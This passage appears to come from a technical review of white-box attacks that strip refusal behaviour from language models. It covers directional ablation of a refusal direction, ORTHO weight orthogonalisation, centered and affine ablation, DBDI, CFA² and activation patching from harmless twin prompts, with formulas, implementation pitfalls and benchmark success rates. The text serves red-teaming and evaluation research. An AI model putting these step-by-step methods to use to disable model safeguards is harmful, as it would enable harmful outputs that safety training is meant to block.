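This result alone doesn't show that the direction causes refusal, since removing it might have damaged something else that refusal depends on. They therefore also added $r$, as in the yoga example, on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), which uses the same operations to reduce unnecessary refusals, notes that addition is applied at a single layer and removal at every layer. This makes sense because an added vector persists through later layers unless something cancels it.

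Arditi and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The reverse test is slightly less independent than it looks, because the selection step had already rejected every candidate that failed to induce refusals on the validation prompts, but it does show that the effect carries over to new prompts. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, which matters less for a baseline as long as removing the direction suppresses refusal.

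### Subtracting a fixed amount instead

An attacker could also reverse the second test by subtracting a fixed vector from the activations at one layer. This is a form of activation steering. Unlike in ablation, the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the input.

In the toy example, subtracting a fixed length of 4 along $\hat{r}$ turns $x = (3, 4, 2)$ into $(0.6, 0.8, 2)$, which reduces its component along $\hat{r}$ from 5 to 1. The vector $y = (1, -0.5, 2)$ has a component of only $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the same subtraction gives $(-1.4, -3.7, 2)$, with a component of −3.8. Ablation would change $y$ only slightly, to $(0.88, -0.66, 2)$.

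| | Component before | After ablation | After subtracting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = (3, 4, 2)$ | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| $y = (1, -0.5, 2)$ | 0.2 | 0 | −3.8 |

If $x$ comes from a harmful request and $y$ from a harmless one, the fixed subtraction removes most of the refusal component from $x$ but pushes $y$ far from where the model's activations normally lie. Arditi and colleagues saw this pattern in real activations. When they subtracted the full difference-in-means vector, the models stopped refusing about as reliably as under ablation but became worse at predicting harmless text. On ordinary answers that Llama 3 8B had written, its prediction loss rose from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 under ablation. "Steering along the refusal direction" may therefore refer to quite different attacks in two papers, and subtracting a fixed vector also requires choosing the vector's length.

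### Why a weight edit does the same thing as ablation

ORTHO takes each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and replaces it with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W.$$

To see why this has the same effect as ablation, write $P = I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that $Px$ is $x$ with its component along $\hat{r}$ removed. Suppose that a matrix $W$ receives some input $t$ and adds its output to the stream:

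$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + Wt.$$

Ablation projects the result:

$$Px_{\text{post}} = Px_{\text{pre}} + PWt.$$

If the attack has already removed the direction at every earlier step, then $x_{\text{pre}}$ has no component left and $Px_{\text{pre}} = x_{\text{pre}}$. This leaves

$$Px_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + (PW)t,$$

and $PW$ is exactly the edited matrix $W'$. So adding the output of the edited matrix gives the same vector as adding the original output and then ablating.

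The embedding matrix writes the first vector into the residual stream, so editing that matrix makes the edited model start from the same vector as the ablated one. The first attention block then gets the same input in both models and computes the same $t$, and its edited output matrix adds the same vector that ablation would have left. The same holds for the first MLP and every block above it, so the two models have identical residual streams throughout and produce the same probabilities.

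In the toy example, if a matrix has columns $(3, 4, 2)$ and $(1, -0.5, 2)$, the edit changes them to $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0.88, -0.66, 2)$. Neither new column has a component along $\hat{r}$, so the matrix's output, which is a weighted sum of its columns, can't have one either.

In an ordinary transformer, the matrices to edit are the token embeddings, any positional embeddings, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts. Any output biases need the same edit. Shi and colleagues state that the argument assumes the attacker has found every matrix that writes to the stream and that the model simply adds their outputs together. If the attacker ablates only at the boundaries between layers, the MLP can still read the refusal component that the attention part has just written. ORTHO prevents the attention part from writing that component, so the two attacks would differ slightly in this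 case.

Removing the direction at run time and editing it out of the weights are also exactly equivalent only in exact arithmetic. Shi and colleagues worked with a model that stores its weights at low precision, and rounding put some of the direction back. With exact projections at run time, the model refused 3.1% of harmful requests. It refused 18.8% with an early version of the saved edit and 9.4% with a more careful one.

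*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the two forms interchangeably but notes that they represent different threats because each requires a different kind of access.

### Stopping a matrix from writing or from reading

ORTHO puts the projection on the left of the matrix. Moving it to the right gives a different attack:

$$W'_{\text{write}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W, \qquad W'_{\text{read}} = W - W\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}.$$

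A write-side edit makes $\hat{r}^{\top}W' = 0$, so the matrix's output has no component along the direction. A read-side edit makes $W'\hat{r} = 0$, so the input's component along the direction no longer affects the matrix's output. Given $x = (3, 4, 2)$, a matrix with a read-side edit produces the same output as it would for $(0, 0, 2)$, but the stream still contains $(3, 4, 2)$, and every unedited matrix still uses all of it.

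*The Geometry of Learning* (2026) lists which matrices read from the residual stream and which write to it. The attention query, key and value matrices and the MLP input matrices read from it, as does the unembedding, which produces scores for the next token at the end. The attention and MLP output matrices write to it. An attacker could edit all the matrices that read from the stream instead of those that write to it, but the result wouldn't be quite the same. Models rescale the stream by its length before reading it, and that length would still include the refusal component.

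*Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) deliberately uses a read-side edit. It computes a correction to one layer's output in a video-generating model, then folds that correction into the next layer's weights.

The CFA² paper is confusing about which side of the weight matrix it edits. Zhou and colleagues call their edit weight orthogonalisation, the same name that Arditi and colleagues use, but give the formula $W_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{out}}dd^{\top}$, where $d$ is their defence-related direction. They also state that the new matrix maps $d$ to zero, which makes this a read-side edit, and they apply it where the model turns its final hidden state into token probabilities. On this description, the direction remains in the stream at every layer, and the edit removes its effect only at the last step.

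That makes their comparison with ORTHO harder to interpret. Both methods remove one direction from the weights. Zhou and colleagues say that they kept the weight edit fixed while changing how they found the direction, and their result for the standard direction is the same 38.17% average that they report for ORTHO. If they used the printed formula throughout, their ORTHO baseline isn't the edit that Arditi and colleagues published. If they used the original edit for ORTHO, the two methods differ in both the direction and the edit. The discrepancy may only be one of notation, because some software stores matrices transposed, and the printed expression would then be a write-side edit. But their statement that the new matrix maps $d$ to zero is evidence against this explanation. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by stating which matrices were edited and on which side.

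### Edits that miss part of the model

A write-side edit works fully only if it covers every component that writes to the residual stream. This is harder in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each expert writes to the stream through its own output matrix, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* edits each expert separately with the same direction.

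Shi and colleagues measured what happens when an edit omits some of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Their model had 320 billion parameters, and most of its layers had 288 experts each. Ablation tools commonly look up matrices by name, but this model's expert matrices don't have the expected names. Editing only the matrices such a tool would find lowered the refusal rate by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 77.6 points when the edit included the experts.

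The experts alone don't account for the difference. Editing only the attention outputs lowered refusals by 3.9 points, editing only the ordinary MLPs by 1.6, and editing only the experts by 14.8. Nearly three-quarters of the full effect appeared only when all the matrices were edited together. This is expected if, after a partial edit, the unedited matrices keep writing the direction and later layers keep responding to it.

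The incomplete edit runs without any error message, and the resulting table would make the model appear to resist ORTHO. The equivalence above makes this easy to check. After a complete edit, the component along $\hat{r}$ should be zero at every layer, apart from rounding, so a larger value means the edit has missed something.

### When no candidate qualifies

Chang and colleagues had a problem one stage earlier, when selecting the refusal direction. They took three 1-billion-parameter base models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. They gave each one the same safety training four times, changing only the order of the examples, which produced twelve chat models. Then they applied the usual filters to the 112 candidates in each model.

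No combination of layer and position passed the filters in all twelve models, and the most successful one passed in only five. In five other models no candidate passed, so the KL requirement was dropped to leave something to choose from. The filtering rule that Arditi and colleagues describe in their paper would have allowed one more layer than the rule in their released code.

Chang and colleagues then compared two ways of running the attack. One measured and ablated the direction at the same layer and position in every model, using the combination that had passed most often. The other used each model's best candidate. They counted an attack as effective if it at least doubled the share of plainly harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. Before the attack, that share was between 22% and 30%.

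The shared site met this standard in ten of the twelve models, and each model's own site met it in all twelve. In the other two models, the shared site raised the share by factors of 1.92 and 1.79, while their own sites raised it about fourfold. So a researcher who copies a layer and position from another model, even a nearly identical one, may get a much weaker baseline. As a control in three models, ablating a random direction changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

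The filters weren't a reliable guide to the best direction either. Chang and colleagues dropped the KL requirement for five models, and all five answered about 95% or more of the harmful requests. The two weakest results, 80% and 88%, came from directions that had passed every filter, and both of those models answered more requests at the shared site. This isn't very surprising, since the selection relies on 32 prompts and the first token of each reply. Following the published recipe exactly therefore doesn't guarantee a strong baseline, and researchers should report what they did if no direction passed.

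### Why zero may be the wrong target

Ablation sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero often doesn't mean "no refusal". A model's activations usually lie far from the zero vector, so harmless prompts can also have a large component along the direction. For example, if the average component is 6 for harmless prompts and 9 for harmful ones, setting it to zero takes both well outside the normal range.

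Their alternative is to set the component to its harmless average, by adding that average back after the ablation:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x + \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the mean activation for harmless prompts. In the example, the component becomes 6 for every prompt. Marshall and colleagues tried this near the middle of ten models. In one of them, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced strings of meaningless characters, and the corrected version produced readable text.

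Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work out exactly what the wrong zero point does in one special case, where the ablation takes place only after the last layer. From there, the model merely rescales the hidden state $h$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score, or logit, for each token:

$$\ell(h) = W_U\,\frac{Gh}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

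Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $G$ is a fixed matrix that scales each of them. Removing a unit direction $u$ subtracts $(h^{\top}u)\,u$ from $h$. Because multiplying by $W_U G$ is linear, this subtracts a multiple of the fixed vector $W_U G u$ from the scores. Ablation also changes the length of $h$, but that only multiplies all the scores by the same positive number $\tau$. The result is

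$$\ell(h') = \tau\left[\ell(h) - \sqrt{d}\;\kappa\, f\right], \qquad \kappa = \frac{h^{\top}u}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad f = W_U G u.$$

The vector $f$, which Dang and Ngo call the footprint, is the same for every prompt and determines which tokens become more or less likely. The gate $\kappa$, the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the direction, determines how strongly the edit acts on a particular prompt. An attack is useful only if the gate is large on harmful prompts and near zero on harmless ones.

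The difference in means doesn't guarantee this. Hidden states at the last layer mostly point in a similar direction, whatever the prompt. If $u$ overlaps with $\hat{m}$, the average direction for harmless prompts, the edit also acts on ordinary text, and the average gate on harmless prompts grows in proportion to the overlap $\omega = \lvert u^{\top}\hat{m}\rvert$.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the average hidden state be $(10, 0)$ for harmless prompts and $(4, 8)$ for harmful ones. Their difference is $(-6, 8)$, so $u = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The shared direction is $\hat{m} = (1, 0)$, and the overlap is 0.6. The harmless average has a component of −6 along $u$, and the harmful average has a component of 4. Ablation therefore moves the harmless average further than the harmful one, and both end up at $(6.4, 4.8)$, a point that is typical of neither kind of prompt.

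Dang and Ngo use this to explain two failures. The edit's effect on harmful prompts can be too small to change which token the model chooses. The text can also collapse into repetition if the edit's effect on harmless prompts changes the token scores by more than they normally differ from one another, because the same few tokens then score highest at every step. Making the edit stronger doesn't help, because it multiplies the effect on harmless prompts by the same factor.

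Their correction removes the shared part from the direction before ablating:

$$u_{\text{CA}} = \frac{u - (u^{\top}\hat{m})\,\hat{m}}{\lVert u - (u^{\top}\hat{m})\,\hat{m} \rVert}.$$

In the example, this gives $(-0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$ after rescaling. The harmless average now has a component of 0 and does not move. The harmful average has a component of 8, twice as much as before, and moves to $(4, 0)$. The corrected direction keeps 8 of the original distance of 10 between the two averages, and in general it keeps a share of $\sqrt{1 - \omega^2}$. The offset that Marshall and colleagues proposed would keep all 10, so it is often the stronger attack, but Dang and Ngo found that it altered many more harmless answers in models with a large overlap.

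They tested the correction on eight models. With plain ablation at the last layer, 86% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. The correction reduced this to 19% and raised the attack success rate from 10.3% to 56.7%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose from 33.6% to 62.6%. On the other six models, it changed by no more than 2.6 percentage points. One of these was Gemma 2 9B, where the correction cut the share of collapsed outputs from 50% to 1% but left the success rate at about 14%. Gemma no longer opened with a refusal, but almost half of its answers later avoided the request, which a selection rule based on the first token would not have detected.

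Dang and Ngo call plain ablation at the last layer the standard recipe, but Arditi and colleagues' method, ORTHO, affects every layer, and its selection rule excludes directions from the last fifth of the layers. Dang and Ngo's formula is exact because an edit at the last layer can't influence any later attention or MLP computation. No such formula exists for earlier layers, and they make no claim about them. The experiment with the recurrent network suggests that the zero point can matter there too, but it is still unclear how much it affects ORTHO on ordinary transformers. A low success rate from last-layer ablation, such as the 10.3% for Llama 3.2 3B, shouldn't count as evidence that a model withstands ORTHO.

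## Other internal interventions used as baselines

ORTHO takes one direction from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts and removes it throughout the model. Some later attacks use two directions or find the direction in another way, while others copy activations from a different prompt or add a random vector to them. Even random vectors sometimes stop a model from refusing, so a new method must outperform them before anyone can credit its success to the direction it found.

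### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhang and Sun (2026) argue in *Differentiated Directional Intervention* that a single refusal direction mixes two processes: recognising that a request is harmful and carrying out the refusal. Their attack, Differentiated Bi-Directional Intervention (DBDI), estimates a separate direction for each.

For the harm direction, they compare harmful benchmark requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions, much as Arditi and colleagues did. For the refusal direction, they compare harmful prompts with harmless prompts that have almost the same wording, so that topic and phrasing mostly cancel out. This doesn't quite isolate refusal, because the paired prompts also differ in harmfulness. Separating refusal from harmfulness would take harmful requests that the model answers, or harmless ones that it refuses.

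Instead of averaging the differences, Zhang and Sun stack them as the rows of a matrix $D$ and find the unit vector $v$ that makes $\lVert Dv \rVert$ largest. If most of the differences point roughly the same way, this is close to the difference in means. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart, and set to zero the dimensions of $v$ that the classifier hardly uses. The attack changes the hidden state $h$ at one layer, the one where a classifier best separates the twins:

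$$h' = h - \alpha\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h)\,\hat{r} - \beta\,\hat{v}.$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, $\hat{v}$ is the harm direction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strengths of the two terms. The $\alpha$ term is directional ablation when $\alpha = 1$, and the $\beta$ term subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the prompt.

To check that both parts matter, they tested reduced versions on Llama 2 7B. These are the results with the official chat template:

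| Version | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 7% | 0.015 |
| Full DBDI | 95.96% | 92% | 0.750 |
| Refusal direction only | 1.34% | 73% | 0.369 |
| Harm direction only | 11.34% | 35% | 0.115 |
| Projection for both | 62.88% | 86% | 0.058 |
| Fixed subtraction for both | 9.42% | 16% | 0.004 |

Removing only the refusal direction worked on about 1% of AdvBench requests and 73% of HarmBench requests. Zhang and Sun cite only the AdvBench figures when they describe single-direction attacks as ineffective, and they don't explain the gap. The judge can't be the reason, since they used Llama Guard 3 for both benchmarks. AdvBench isn't simply harder either, because full DBDI did slightly better there. The gap was about the same with a simplified chat template, at 2.11% against 67%. Until someone explains the gap, the AdvBench result is weak evidence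 that an attack needs two directions. It also isn't evidence against ORTHO, which removes its direction at every layer so that later layers can't add it back.

Another of their results sits awkwardly with the idea of two separate directions. When they reversed the order of the two steps, the AdvBench success rate fell to 2.11%. Some algebra shows what this requires. Subtracting the harm vector first and then removing the refusal component gives

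$$h'_{\text{reversed}} = h' + \alpha\beta\,(\hat{r}^{\top}\hat{v})\,\hat{r}.$$

If the directions were at right angles, $\hat{r}^{\top}\hat{v}$ would be zero and the order wouldn't matter, so either the two directions overlap or the software did something that the formula leaves out. For example, with $h = (5, 4)$, $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, $\hat{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the published order gives $(-3, 0)$ and the reversed order gives $(0, 0)$. When $\alpha = 1$, the reversed order, which failed, sets the refusal component to zero, while the published order, which succeeded, pushes it to some other value. This fits Marshall and colleagues' argument that zero may be the wrong target better than it fits the explanation that the intervention nullifies a refusal pathway.

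TwinBreak, which uses twin prompts to find safety-related weights and then deletes those weights, performs about as well as DBDI without using two directions. In Zhang and Sun's own comparison, TwinBreak scores 94% on HarmBench and DBDI scores 91%, but DBDI is slightly ahead on the other two benchmarks.

Other work suggests that refusal has several components, but that an attacker can often ignore this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for different kinds of refusal, but removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 refusal sets still suppressed refusals broadly. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing the usual difference-in-means direction had a success rate of 65% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Removing five directions raised it to 96% when one method was used to find them, but only to 72% or 74%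 with two others. The method of finding the directions seems to matter at least as much as their number.

### Matched prompts and sparse features

CFA², the attack by Zhou and colleagues, still uses a single direction but finds it differently, with a separate remedy for each of two problems they identify. They argue that harmful and harmless prompts ask for different things, so the difference between them mixes the topic with the model's safety response. They also expect an ordinary activation vector to mix several concepts.

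To address the topic problem, they took 100 HarmBench requests that the model refused and paired each with rewritten versions that it had answered. The rewrites came from prompt attacks such as GCG and PAIR, so this internal attack needs successful prompt attacks to calibrate it. The original and its rewrites ask for the same thing, so harmfulness stays fixed, unlike in DBDI's twins. But their wording differs considerably, since the answered version may contain a gibberish suffix or a role-play script, and a feature that distinguishes the two might only detect the attack text.

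For the entanglement problem, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a combination of a few features. It computes feature values $z$, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$, and trains on

$$z = \phi(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'z + b', \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature's column in $W'$ is a direction in activation space. A feature with column $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and value 5 adds $(3, 4, 0)$ to the rebuilt activation.

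Zhou and colleagues ranked the features by how much each one changed on average between the refused and answered versions. They then used a variance-based rule to separate the defence-related feature from those that merely reflect the attack templates. They projected the chosen feature's column, the direction $d$, out of the weights.

Their ablation tries each remedy with and without the other. The figures are average success rates on HarmBench over four models.

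| | Harmful against harmless prompts | Refused against answered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 38.2% (ORTHO) | 48.5% |
| SAE features | 60.5% | 99.5% (CFA²) |

Matched prompts alone add about 10 points and the SAE alone adds about 22. If the two gains added up, the combination would reach about 71%, so nearly 29 points come from using them together. The same pattern appears in all four models and is strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, where the four figures are 17.1%, 28.6%, 45.2% and 99.4%. The ablation doesn't show why the combination works so much better than either method alone. The averages include the 100 calibration requests, but that can't account for the result, because an attack that succeeded on all 100 would still need to succeed on about 99% of the others.

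The more serious doubt is about the edit. Zhou and colleagues state that all four versions use the same one, but their printed formula, a read-side projection at the model's output, isn't the edit that ORTHO uses. It would only subtract a multiple of one fixed list of token scores, much like the last-layer ablation that Dang and Ngo analysed, and would leave every hidden state unchanged for a given text. If the formula is accurate, CFA² would be a borderline case, close to a decoding attack even though it edits weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, Dang and Ngo's corrected direction reached 62.6% and CFA² reached 99.4%. The tests aren't matched, but the gap means either that the SAE found a much better direction or that the real edit covers more of the model than the formula does.

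Zhou and colleagues' ORTHO figure for Llama 2 7B is 22.60%, which matches the 22.6% that Zhang and Sun list from earlier work for the same model and benchmark. The ORTHO version may therefore have used the original write-side edit after all. If so, the gap between 38.2% and 99.5% isn't due to the direction alone. The comparison between 60.5% and 99.5% is safer because both versions are Zhou and colleagues' own.

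### Whether CFA² needs its causal argument

The "front-door" in the name CFA² refers to a method from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It estimates the effect of $A$ on $Y$ when something unobserved, $U$, influences both. This is possible if $A$ affects $Y$ only through a measured intermediate $S$ that $U$ doesn't influence directly:

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(y \mid a', s)\,P(a').$$

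In CFA², $A$ is the model's internal representation of the request, $Y$ is the answer, $S$ is the meaning of the task, and $U$ is the safety mechanism. The notation $do(a)$ means intervening to set $A$ to $a$, rather than observing that $A$ has that value.

Zhou and colleagues treat the task meaning as a fixed function of the representation, $S = f(A)$, which removes the sum over $s$. They call the sum over $a'$ infeasible and use the weight projection instead. This works if the variation due to the safety mechanism lies mostly along $d$. In that case, removing $d$ is an obvious thing to try even without a causal graph.

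Setting $S = f(A)$ also leaves some terms in the formula undefined. The inner sum uses the probability of an answer given the representation $a'$ and the task meaning of $a$. If the representation determines the meaning, that combination can occur only if $a'$ and $a$ mean the same thing, and the probability is otherwise undefined. Pearl's theorem requires every such combination to have a nonzero probability.

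More basically, the argument may not be needed. Front-door adjustment is useful when nobody can intervene on $A$, as with a person's past habits, but an attacker with white-box access can overwrite the representation and see what the model does. The causal argument may well have led to the use of matched prompts, which is a good idea, and the abstract of the CFA² paper says only that the adjustment motivates the approach. The paper later treats its high success rate as support for the causal hypothesis. That goes too far, because the ablation tests matched prompts and sparse features, and someone could have chosen both without knowing about front-door adjustment.

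### Copying activations from a harmless twin

Activation Surgery, by Jenny and colleagues, overwrites the model's representation without using a refusal direction or a calibration set. For each harmful request, the attacker writes a harmless version that changes as few words as possible (one pair swaps "bomb" for "book") and runs the model on both. The attack then copies parts of the hidden state from the harmless run into the harmful run at the last token of the prompt.

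At each layer, a threshold $\tau$ decides which dimensions to change. The attack leaves a dimension alone if the two runs differ by $\tau$ or less. Otherwise it replaces the value with

$$(1 - \gamma)\,h^{\text{twin}} + \gamma\,h^{\text{harmful}},$$

where $\gamma = 0$ copies the twin's value outright and $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing. Suppose the harmful state is $(30, 10, 50)$, the twin's state is $(10, 12, 20)$, and $\tau$ is 5. The middle dimension differs by only 2 and stays at 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the others move halfway, giving $(20, 10, 35)$.

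The attack has to patch the layers in order, because differences computed in advance for every layer would ignore the effect of each patch on later layers. After the attack patches one layer, the model computes the next from the patched state. The attack then compares the result with the twin and patches again.

Jenny and colleagues wanted to avoid a permanent, global change to the model and to see which layers refusal arises in. If the attack copies too much from the twin prompt, the model answers the twin's question, and if it copies too little, the model still refuses. The attack can presumably work because it leaves the prompt's earlier tokens unchanged, so the model can still use the original request.

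On Llama 4 Scout, Activation Surgery produced an actionable answer to 32.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 7.1% for the unattacked model. These figures come from unequal numbers of attempts. Jenny and colleagues ran each request with 32 combinations of $\tau$ and $\gamma$, had a language model rank the promising answers, and read the top three themselves. One good answer counted as a success. Trying up to three twins per request raised the success rate in the cyberattack category from 39.8% to 69.1%, so the choice of twin also matters a lot. Jenny and colleagues didn't compare Activation Surgery with other attacks, partly because they think success rates depend too heavily on this kind of effort. A researcher who uses it as a baseline should therefore fix the number of twins and settings beforehand.

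### Steering with random vectors and harmless features

The simplest internal intervention uses no information about refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added a fixed random vector to the residual stream at one layer, for both the prompt and the answer. Before steering, the models refused all 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests. Random steering raised harmful compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so they don't contribute to these rates.

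They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with SAE features for harmless concepts. At a fairly mild strength, 1,000 of these features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, the same rate as 1,000 random vectors, though the random vectors were added at an earlier layer. In a test on a single request, with layer and strength matched, the features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. In the larger test, 817 of the 1,000 features broke the model's refusal on at least one request, and 353 did so on at least five. A feature for modal verbs, such as "might" and "could", did so on 35. Features that worked on one request usually didn't work on others.

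It's not clear why this happens. One possibility is that these vectors happen to point away from refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* supports this for vectors built to change a model's behaviour. Those vectors raised the success rate of simple prompt attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, and the effect correlated with their overlap with the refusal direction. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar effect from vectors meant to make a model more compliant or have it write in JSON. Both made harmful prompts look more like harmless ones inside the model.

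Korznikov and colleagues, however, found almost no overlap between their harmful SAE features and the refusal direction, and concluded that simple alignment with that direction doesn't explain the effect. This rules out a direct push along the refusal direction at the layer where they steer, but the disturbance could still cause later layers to write less of the refusal direction. Measuring the refusal component in those layers would help to settle this.

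Random vectors can also be used to build a deliberate attack. Korznikov and colleagues chose 20 random vectors that each made the model comply with the same previously refused request, and combined them into one. The combined vector also worked on many requests they hadn't used to choose it. Because its components were selected for their success, it can't serve as a random control.

### Perturbations that follow the gradient

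*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares random vectors with vectors chosen by gradient. The researchers suspected that safety training mostly changes a model's outputs and leaves its internal states fragile, so that slightly disturbing those states would bring back harmful answers.

Their random version draws a vector $\delta$ and rescales it to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the hidden state $h$. They add it at one layer before every new token. This keeps the text fluent, but the disturbance isn't small. For a vector with $d$ dimensions,

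$$\lVert \delta' \rVert^2 = d\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2) = \lVert h \rVert^2,$$

so the added vector $\delta'$ is exactly as long as the hidden state.

The gradient version chooses an opening that agrees to the request, like GCG's target, and computes how the loss on that opening changes with each dimension of the hidden state. It keeps only the sign of each value, so a gradient of $(2, -0.5, 1)$ becomes $(1, -1, 1)$. The printed formula adds this vector, which would make the opening less likely. This is probably a notation error, and the vector should be subtracted. The attack takes a single step, whereas the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues adjusts its vectors over many steps.

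Gu and colleagues tested 100 AdvBench requests at every layer. They measured both the share of requests for which the attack worked at at least one layer and the success rate at the best single layer.

| Model | Vector | Any layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Random | 96% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gradient | 99% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Random | 89% | 45% |
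| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Gradient | 100% | 74% |

The any-layer score makes random vectors look almost as good as the gradient because it allows so many attempts. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of success at each of Qwen 2.5 7B's 28 layers, it would break about 95% of requests in at least one layer. Real layers aren't independent, but the best-layer score is still much more informative. On that score, the gradient beats random vectors by 41 points on Llama and 29 on Qwen. Comparing it with the unattacked models, which almost never complied, would make the gain look about twice as large.

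### What a direction has to beat

A success rate well above that of the unattacked model shows that the intervention had an effect. To show that the choice of direction matters, a researcher has to compare it with other directions while keeping everything else as similar as possible, including the size of the change, which is the easiest thing to get wrong.

An attack that adds a vector needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length, because the results vary a lot with length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three random directions and found no effect when the added vector was shorter than the hidden state. When it was longer, one of the three partly broke down the model's refusals. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, reports no systematic effect from random directions.

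For attacks that remove a direction, the usual control is to remove a random direction instead, which is too easy to beat because it barely changes the hidden state. In $d$ dimensions, the component of a hidden state along a random unit vector is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the state's length. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.6%, and removing ten random directions takes out only about 5%. Consistent with this, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* found that removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The control is still worth running, because it raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45% on Qwen 3 1.7B, the smallest model tested.

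A stricter control would move the hidden state as far as the real ablation does, but in a random direction $\hat{g}$:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{g}.$$

With $x = (3, 4, 2)$ and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, ablating $\hat{r}$ moves the state by 5. If $\hat{g} = (0, 0, 1)$, removing $\hat{g}$ moves it by only 2, but the stricter control moves it by 5 along $\hat{g}$, to $(3, 4, -3)$. Another option is to remove a direction that carries real but irrelevant information. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), which examines refusals of politically sensitive questions, removes sentiment and formality directions as controls, alongside random ones.

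The control also needs the same number of attempts. ORTHO picks the best of perhaps a hundred candidates, so the matching control is the best of a hundred random directions, chosen on the same validation prompts and then tested on new ones. Picking the best of many candidates can make a large difference. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, SAE features succeeded 4.6% of the time on average, but the best one succeeded on 35% of requests. The 35% is somewhat inflated because they picked the feature using the same requests that produced the score.

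Zhou and colleagues report a random control for CFA², in which a random intervention on the SAE's features succeeded 5.2% of the time, against 98.5% for the chosen feature. However, most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so a random choice may change very little. A harder test would use a feature that is strongly active on harmful requests but unrelated to refusal. For Activation Surgery, the equivalent would be to copy activations from an unrelated harmless prompt, with the same 32 settings and the same manual review. DBDI's reduced versions test whether the attack needs both of its directions, but they don't test whether two other vectors would have worked as well.

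## Comparing attack success fairly

Random controls show whether the choice of direction matters. To rank one attack above another, a researcher also needs success rates that measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare unlike quantities, or use measurements that poorly reflect what they want to measure, and then draw unsupported conclusions about which attack is stronger.

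The papers on ORTHO, DBDI and CFA² each rank an internal intervention against prompt attacks in a table. All three use HarmBench, so readers can check many of their figures against the benchmark's published results.

### ORTHO with and without the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues generated one answer per request with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and limited each answer to 512 tokens. They judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier. The benchmark's rules call for each model's default system prompt, but they also ran ORTHO without one. The last column below comes from HarmBench's published results, not from their paper.

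| Model (all 2023) | ORTHO, default system prompt | ORTHO, no system prompt | Prompt-specific GCG, as they list it | Prompt-specific GCG, same requests as ORTHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
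| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | – | – |

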